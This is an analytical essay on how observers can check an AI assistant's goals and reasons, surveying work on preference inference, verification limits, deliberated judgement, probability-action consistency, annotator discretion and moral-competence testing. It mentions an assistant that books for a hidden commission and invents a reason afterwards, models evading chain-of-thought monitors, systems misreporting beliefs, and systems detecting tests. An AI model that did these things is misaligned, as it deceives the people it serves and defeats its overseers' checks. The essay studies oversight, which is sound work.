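An observer with enough access can restore a program to an earlier state and run the same choice a thousand times. This can't be done with people, since a traveller who has been to Lisbon once is changed by the trip. The observer could also compare runs in which the assistant deliberates with runs in which it has to answer at once. A difference between them would show that deliberation affects the choice, but not whether it changed the assistant's ends or only helped it find the best means to them.

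### Goals and the way an agent pursues them

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest way to Barcelona, and her assistant books a €90 flight when there is a €40 bus. The assistant may want a low fare but be bad at finding one, or it may be good at finding what it wants and want her to have more time in the city. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

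They are concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which says how good each act is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair that satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi$$

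For every reward function and every policy, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Three further pairs show how badly an observer could go wrong about an assistant that always books the cheapest trip:

- It has no goals at all, and its planner books the cheapest trip whatever the reward.
- It values each booking it makes for its own sake, and its planner takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
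- It hates each booking it makes, and its planner always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward.

The second pair uses the same device as the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does. All three predict every booking, and so does the ordinary explanation that the assistant wants to save money and is good at it. More observation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

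A helper that is wrong about a person's goal can serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could, judged by the person's true reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the evidence would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

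Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones, however far-fetched they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the whole policy. The three strange pairs contain little else, so they are among the simplest that fit. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair from its exact opposite, an agent that has the reverse goals and acts against them, because a program can produce the opposite pair by adding two minus signs. These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, which is true of any ordinary one.

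They also conjecture that the explanation we would endorse is considerably more complex than the strange ones. Their main argument is that a full account of a person's biases would need an enormous amount of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The argument is persuasive for humans but less so for a simple booking program, whose biases might take only a page to describe.

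Yet people judge one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, which they call normative assumptions, and that people did not get these from observation alone. One example would be that people seldom choose the option they consider worst, which excludes the assistant that hates every booking. With a few such assumptions, an observer might be able to infer the rest from data.

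The result is therefore a reason to state one's assumptions rather than to give up on inferring goals. It matters most for agents unlike us, since our assumptions about other people may not hold for them. It applies only to an observer whose sole evidence is behaviour, and not to one who can also read an assistant's program or use its stated beliefs and reasons as evidence.

### Whether a program can verify every agent

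A record of good choices covers only the situations that have come up. An assistant that has kept within a €500 limit on a thousand trips might still exceed it on the next one. An observer who had the assistant's program could try to determine from it whether the assistant will ever exceed the limit, but Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no general procedure can do this for every agent.

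In his model, an agent acts, perceives something, acts again, and so on. A history is the sequence of acts and perceptions so far, and a policy *P* is a computable rule that gives the next act for each history. The standard of behaviour is a set *G* of good histories. An agent meets the standard if, whenever its history is good, its next act keeps it good whatever it then perceives:

$$h\,P(h)\,x \in G \quad \text{for every } h \in G \text{ and every perception } x$$

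Jilk assumes that the standard is non-trivial, meaning that some histories are good and some are not, and viable, meaning that the agent starts out good and can always continue a good history with a good act. From these assumptions he argues that some policy always meets the standard and another breaks it. He then applies Rice's theorem, which says that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. Meeting the standard is such a property, so no procedure can decide for every agent whether the agent meets it.

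Suppose an assistant runs another program one step at a time between bookings, and spends €10,000 on the traveller's card if that program ever finishes. The assistant will break its €500 limit only if the program finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A procedure that could verify whether any given assistant will stay within its limit could determine this, so no such procedure can exist.

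The proof needs two small assumptions that Jilk does not state. The first is that some act would be good whatever the result, because an agent has to act before it perceives the result. His definition of viability requires only that each possible result has some good act, which may differ from one result to the next. Under that definition, a standard that requires guessing a coin toss correctly is viable, although no agent could be sure of meeting it. The second assumption is that some program can find the good acts. Both assumptions hold for a simple rule such as a spending limit, because the assistant can always meet it by buying nothing, so the conclusion holds for rules of that kind.

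Jilk is arguing against writers who speak of guaranteeing that general AI will be safe. His theorem rules out a single procedure that gives certain answers for all agents, but it leaves open proofs about particular agents. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never does anything stays within its spending limit. If an assistant has a fixed number of internal states, and the standard can also be tracked with a fixed number, a computer can in principle check every combination. Engineers already prove properties of microprocessors, though the work is arduous. For a learning agent, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn, and the developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code.

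Checking single acts is much easier. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks each proposed act before it takes effect and replaces any act that breaks the rules. To enforce a spending limit, the governor only has to add up the payments. Its developers can verify it once, and the agent can then learn and deliberate in any way. A governor could also recompute the scores for the three cities, block a booking in Leeds and allow one in Lisbon or Barcelona.

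Such a governor needs a rule that a computer can apply to every case, which restricts the choice of rules if the agent can write other programs. A rule against creating any program that would ever overspend brings back the original problem, because the governor would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. The rules could instead require every new program to have the same governor, but Jilk notes that this limits what the agent can build, and that it may be hard to tell whether an act installs the governor. The rules must also stop the agent from tampering with its own governor.

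Choosing rules that lead to good results is a harder problem. Jilk distinguishes verification, which checks acts against rules, from validation, which checks whether following the rules has the consequences we want. A governor can confirm that an assistant paid less than €500 for a room that the listing describes as quiet, but not that the traveller will be able to sleep there. Validation requires a model of the world, and even our best models predict people poorly. Jilk also warns against checking an agent's intentions instead of its acts. A module inside an assistant might provably intend only good holidays while the code around it misreads the hotel listings.

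## Checking the reasons behind a choice

Suppose an assistant says it booked a village guesthouse for the traveller because she has slept badly for months and the village is quiet. An observer can now check the reason as well as the booking. The observer can look up whether the village is quiet. It is harder to check whether quiet is a good enough reason to stay there, and harder still to check whether that reason led to the booking. The assistant might have booked the guesthouse for a commission and added the reason afterwards.

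Stated reasons give an observer evidence beyond the agent's behaviour, but they help her only if they have some connection with the choice.

### Judgements that survive objections

Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, propose a way to check whether a person has good reasons by her own standards. They have in mind an analyst who wants to give a client recommendations that the client truly endorses. An assistant that advises a traveller is in much the same position. A deliberated judgement is, roughly, one the client would consider well grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. The idea comes from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, who were interested in the opinions a person holds after revising them so thoroughly that new considerations no longer change them.

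Suppose the question is whether the traveller should stay at the guesthouse.

- Argument: she needs sleep, and the village is quiet.
- Counter-argument: a railway line runs past the guesthouse, so it will be noisy.
- Reply: no trains run between nine in the evening and eight in the morning.

Cailloux and Meinard work with two relations, both of which depend on what the client thinks. An argument supports a proposition if she thinks that she should accept the proposition if the argument holds. One argument trumps another if she thinks it makes the other ineffective. Here the railway trumps the argument about quiet, and the timetable trumps the railway. The client may change her mind about what trumps what, because she has heard something new or just because her mood has changed. An argument is decisive if nothing ever trumps it, whatever state of mind she is in. The other definitions follow:

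- A proposition is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, there is a decisive argument that always trumps that one.
- The client's deliberated judgement consists of all the justifiable propositions.

The argument about quiet is not decisive, because the objection about the railway trumps it in at least one state of mind. But the assistant can add a reply to the argument, saying that she needs sleep and that the railway past the guesthouse has no trains at night. If nothing trumps this longer argument, staying at the guesthouse is justifiable and belongs to her deliberated judgement, even if she would reject it today because she has heard only about the railway.

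More than one answer can be justifiable. If one forecast predicts rain, an equally credible one predicts a dry day, and the client has no other evidence, both predictions may belong to her deliberated judgement. Similarly, the traveller may have a decisive argument for going to Lisbon and another for going to Barcelona. Both cities then remain in the permissible set, and we cannot use her deliberated judgement to check whether an assistant chose well between them.

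### Testing a model of someone's judgement

Nobody can observe a deliberated judgement directly, because the client would have to consider every argument in every state of mind, including arguments nobody has thought of yet. An analyst can only ask her whether one argument trumps another and record what she thinks at that moment. If she says yes, the first argument trumps the second in at least one state of mind, but perhaps not in all of them.

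The analyst therefore builds a model, which is a list of arguments for certain propositions together with replies to objections. The model is valid if the propositions it supports are exactly those in the client's deliberated judgement. Since the analyst cannot check this directly, Cailloux and Meinard substitute a test that relies only on questioning her:

1. She agrees that each argument in the model supports the proposition it is meant to support.
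2. Whenever she thinks that an objection trumps one of these arguments, the model contains a reply that she agrees trumps the objection.
3. Whenever some argument supports a proposition that the model leaves out, the model contains an objection that she agrees trumps that argument.

They prove that any model which passes this test is valid, provided that four conditions hold:

- Answerability: if she sometimes thinks that an objection succeeds and sometimes that it fails, there is a further argument that trumps the objection. A change of mood is not enough.
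- Reinstatement: if a decisive reply always defeats an objection, there is a stronger version of the original argument that avoids the objection and is open to no new ones.
- Bounded width: no argument faces infinitely many counter-arguments.
- Bounded length: there are no endless chains of counter-arguments, and no circles in which each argument trumps the next.

Reinstatement also means that a model cannot pass on the strength of a bad reply. Suppose the timetable lists only passenger trains, and freight trains run all night. That fact defeats the reply, so by the same condition there is a stronger version of the railway objection that mentions the freight trains. The model fails unless it has an answer to that objection too.

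Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic". Anyone can reword an objection in countless ways, and badly phrased arguments can lead a person back to where they started. In their example, a politician is deciding whether to promise more money for biodiversity. Her analyst finds one argument in favour, based on a large survey, and two objections, that the survey's measure is too rough and that "biodiversity" is too abstract to value. He has a reply to each objection, but to conclude that the promise is justifiable, he must assume that no argument he has missed would make a difference, and even a slightly reworded objection would count as a missed argument.

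A second theorem therefore applies similar, weaker conditions to a smaller set of arguments, as long as that set covers the topic. Roughly, a set covers the topic if its arguments can defeat or replace any argument outside it. These conditions are much more realistic, but someone still has to show that the set covers the topic. Cailloux and Meinard say an analyst could treat the conditions as axioms about reasoning, as hypotheses to test on people, or as rules that the client agrees to follow, such as not changing her mind because of her mood. They report no trial of the method, and say it will fulfil its promise only if researchers develop practical applications.

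### What stability shows

If the traveller still favours the guesthouse after hearing the objections, she endorses the reasoning as well as the result. Neither a record of her bookings nor a survey that presented only one side could show this. Psychologists have tested whether people find the arguments for expected utility convincing, but Cailloux and Meinard don't consider the results conclusive, partly because the results depend on whether people also heard the counter-arguments.

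However, a judgement can be stable because the person is stubborn. If a client never accepts that any objection succeeds, no argument ever trumps another for her, so all her arguments are decisive and every conclusion she has an argument for is justifiable. She also satisfies all four conditions, since she has no objections to waver over or form into chains. Cailloux and Meinard deliberately avoid judging a client by outside standards, which they would consider paternalistic. That is reasonable for an adviser, but it means that stability cannot show that a judgement is true or that the chosen option is good.

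The result also depends on who supplies the objections. An assistant that earns a commission from the guesthouse could mention the railway, an objection it can answer, and leave out the damp in the bedrooms. An observer who wants to rely on the test should therefore get the objections from someone with no stake in the booking.

She could also question the assistant about its own judgement. In one respect this is easier than questioning a person, because she can put the same objection to a thousand fresh copies of the program, varying the words and the order. That comes closer to checking every state of mind, though it is still only a sample. The assistant's judgement is not stable if it abandons the guesthouse after any objection, however weak, but if it never gives way, it may be like the stubborn client.

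An assistant that responds sensibly to every objection could still be defending a choice it made for some other reason. Its written chain of reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where OpenAI had instructed them to.

### Whether stated probabilities match actions

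When an agent's stated reason is a probability, an observer can compare it with what the agent does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave language models a patient's details and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to make a diagnosis. They then tested whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the decisions.

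The first part of the test is that an agent's stated probability should include everything it has used to predict the facts. Once we know the stated probability *p*, learning the agent's act *a* should tell us nothing more about whether the patient has the condition, *θ*:

$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p)$$

Suppose a travel assistant states a 0.3 chance of cancellation for each of 100 trains. It books 50 of them and chooses the bus over the other 50. Five of the booked trains are cancelled, and 25 of the avoided ones are. The total of 30 matches the stated probability, but someone who thought all the trains equally risky could have avoided the unreliable ones this well only by luck. The assistant's decisions drew on information that its stated probabilities left out. If we use its bookings as well as its stated probabilities to predict cancellations, our mean squared error falls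 from 0.21 to 0.17, or by about 19 per cent.

The second part is that the agent's choices should move in the right direction as its stated probability rises. The more likely a doctor thinks heart disease is, the more they should lean towards acts that are worth more if the patient has it. Yamin and colleagues look for any set of relative values that would make a model's choices move the right way, and count a failure only if there is none, so they don't need to know how much the model values each act. They also allow for some randomness, so an agent need not maximise expected utility exactly. But its utilities must depend only on the act and the patient's condition, not on the details it was shown, because otherwise a utility function would fit any behaviour. They prove that a record passes both parts exactly when it could have come from such a near-rational agent who really held the stated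 beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first part, though to different degrees. Knowing the act reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was too uncertain to exclude zero. On the second part, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six did not clearly move in the wrong direction, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

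Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but informative summaries of what guides their decisions. That seems fair, within limits. They acknowledge that a system sophisticated enough to misreport its beliefs deliberately could pass both parts. The models' stated probabilities were also inconsistent with one another. The chance that a train runs, for example, should equal the average of its chances on wet and dry days, weighted by how likely each kind of day is. The models' medical estimates typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program's did, and models whose probabilities matched their actions well were not necessarily more consistent.

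The test also applies only to matters of fact. If an assistant booked Lisbon instead of Barcelona, checking whether it gave architecture the right weight requires some other comparison.

### How people and models use their discretion

To train a language model, developers show annotators two possible responses, ask which is better or safer, and use the answers as training data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the annotators' latitude with a judge's discretion in applying the law, and proposes ways to measure how annotators use it.

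Buyl and colleagues start with a list of principles, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, and consider which of two responses each principle favours. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, there is a consensus. If principles favour different responses, there is a conflict. If no principle favours either response, the principles are indifferent. Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to choose against a consensus, because a consensus leaves nothing to decide. In a conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle matters more, as an assistant does when its permissible set contains both a cheap trip and a beautiful one.

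They applied this to two public datasets of people's choices, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had the language model GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. The table shows how often people and programs went against a consensus. The programs include reward models, which learn to score responses from people's choices.

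| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |
| Llama-3 8B, before fine-tuning | 66.1% | 48.2% |

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human annotators, because some of them may have had good reasons that are missing from the 21 principles. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, and Anthropic largely left its annotators to use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o's figures are not evidence of good judgement, because GPT-4o also decided what the principles favoured and so determined the consensus it was measured against. The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

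Cases where principles conflict are more useful to an observer, because they show how an agent uses its discretion. Suppose cheapness conflicts with quiet in 100 bookings, and the assistant favours cheapness in 80 of them. Buyl and colleagues calculate this proportion, here 0.8, for every pair of principles. They then give each principle a single priority score, using a method like the one that rates chess players, so that the difference between two scores predicts which principle will prevail. They can measure how differently two annotators use their discretion by counting the pairs of principles that the annotators rank in opposite orders.

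Reward models trained on people's choices can reportedly match people's priorities closely, but using them to train a language model may not pass those priorities on. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as their developers supplied them, differed significantly from the human annotators.

An observer could use the same method to catch an assistant that puts low price first in 80 per cent of conflicts when the traveller does so in 30 per cent of the same cases. This works better than checking bookings one at a time, since each booking might be permissible. But the observer can't tell the assistant's reasons from the proportion. Two assistants could each put low price first in 80 per cent of conflicts, one when the traveller is short of money and the other when the cheap hotel pays a commission.

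### Whether the stated reason makes a difference

An observer can tell those two assistants apart by changing the facts and seeing whether the choice changes. In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, the philosopher Joshua May and others call for tests of whether language models respond to the right considerations. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

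UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, describes several obstacles to testing competence. Models have been trained on most of the moral questions that experts have devised, along with the commentary on them, so a model may give a good answer from memory. Testers therefore need new questions, including some designed to mislead a system that only guesses what people want to hear. Models are also sensitive to the form of a question. In one case, researchers got opposite answers to identical questions when they asked for a brief open-ended response instead of offering multiple choices. Testers should therefore repeat each case in several wordings and formats.

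They should also vary the details of each case, changing some that matter morally and some that do not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent system should respond to the party and ignore the day. The same method can test an assistant's stated reason for booking the guesthouse:

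| What the observer changes | If quiet was the reason | If the commission was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nightclub opens next door | chooses somewhere else | still books the guesthouse |
| The commission ends | still books the guesthouse | may choose somewhere else |
| The guesthouse changes its name | still books the guesthouse | still books the guesthouse |

This check follows Helzner's advice to vary a system's inputs, but varies reasons as well as numbers. It is probably the best way to test whether a stated reason is genuine, because it doesn't rely on the assistant's account of itself. If two reasons, such as quiet and the commission, would each have been enough, removing only one would not change the choice, so an observer needs to try removing both. She can also test for the commission only if she thinks of it.

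An agent can respond to a consideration that is not a good one, and cultures differ on which considerations are good. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and do not expect a clever test to solve the problem. The roadmap is a plan for such tests. May doubts that current systems are morally competent, but he mainly objects that people credit them with moral expertise when nobody has a test for it.

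### Calculation against open deliberation

None of these studies compares an agent that calculates expected utility with one that deliberates openly on the same decisions, so they don't show which chooses better. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* compares several set-ups for moral deliberation. In one, several language models raise principles, counter-arguments and reasons on both sides, drawing on stored ethical principles and earlier reasoning. This set-up scored highest for consistency and for how well it justified its advice, while a single agent scored highest for following the procedure. But the scores were internal to the system, and all the set-ups scored highly.

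Comparing the agents directly would require a standard of success. Scoring the bookings by the traveller's original ends would favour the agent that calculates, while scoring them by her revised ends would favour one that changes what she wants. People could judge the bookings without knowing which method produced them, which seems fairer, but the result would be only as good as their judgement. The agents should also have the same information and the same time to think. Otherwise, one might make a better booking because it found a cheaper train, not because of how it weighed its ends.

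### Limits, track records and independent judges

Giving an agent more room for judgement makes it harder to check. The essay *Aligning to Virtues* proposes training AI systems to have virtues such as honesty and kindness, mainly because virtues are more flexible than fixed rules and give a system less reason to seek power than a goal to maximise does. The main drawback, according to the essay, is that virtues leave a system more leeway in how it decides, so it is harder to tell whether the training has worked. The essay argues that this problem will increasingly apply to AI in general, so developers may as well plan for it.

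Although that is a good reason to plan, it is a poor reason to grant more leeway than necessary. A critic in the discussion adds that people agree on words like "integrity" but disagree enormously about how to apply them. For example, an observer who checks an assistant's choice only against the word "kind" could approve booking the village, booking the resort, or refusing to book anything until the traveller has seen a doctor.

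Developers can reduce how much judgement needs checking by limiting the permissible set. In the earlier example, Lisbon scores 8 for low cost and 5 for architecture, Barcelona scores the reverse, and the assistant may give cost any weight from 0.45 to 0.55. If the traveller's weight lies in that range, the city the assistant books will score at most 0.3 below the better one. If the assistant could use any weight from 0 to 1, the gap could be as large as 3. These bounds hold whatever the assistant's reasons were, so limits are the most dependable response where a bad choice would do serious harm.

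The guarantee fails if the limits are wrong. If the traveller's weight on cost is really 0.8, Lisbon is better for her by 1.8, but Barcelona would still pass a check against the permitted range. Somebody also has to set that range, and *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public documents, points out that developers often build in their own judgements when they choose the principles and thresholds. Tighter limits are usually still an improvement, because other people can examine a published range and object to it before the assistant books anything.

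Judging the assistant by its track record on cases with known answers requires less agreement about how it should reason. This works well for predictions, such as whether trains will run. For values, testers could use cases where every principle favours the same option, such as a choice between two hotels when one is cheaper, quieter and closer to the station. They would need a fair number of cases, because an assistant that gets 5 per cent of them wrong still has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right. That chance falls below 5 per cent only with 59 in a row.

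Even a perfect record on clear cases is weak evidence of how a system will handle unclear ones, where added judgement matters most. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), doubt that moral questions have a "ground truth" to score verdicts against, and want evaluators to assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent. Test results can also be misleading if the system has seen the answers or can tell that it is being tested. *Aligning to Virtues* predicts that hiding a system's real situation from it will become increasingly hard. Checking a record of ordinary bookings would avoid that problem, but these seldom have an agreed answer.

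Truly independent judges can assess cases that have no agreed answer. GPT-4o's almost perfect agreement with its own reading of the principles shows that a system's approval of itself is weak evidence. People can also be too easily impressed. According to May, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. An assistant's explanation could therefore persuade the judges even if it isn't the real reason for the choice. It would be safer for the judges to decide each case before seeing the assistant's choice and explanation, and then to hear objections from someone else.

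When the judges disagree, the assistant has not necessarily made a mistake. If five of ten judges would book Lisbon and the other five Barcelona, both are probably permissible. If all ten reject the booking, the assistant needs to justify it, though the judges may share a prejudice. Judges are also expensive, so they can usually review only a sample. If the assistant makes 20 bad bookings in 1,000 and the judges examine 50 at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad booking. That may be acceptable for holidays, where they can correct the assistant after a few bad bookings, but not for choices where the first mistake could be a disaster.
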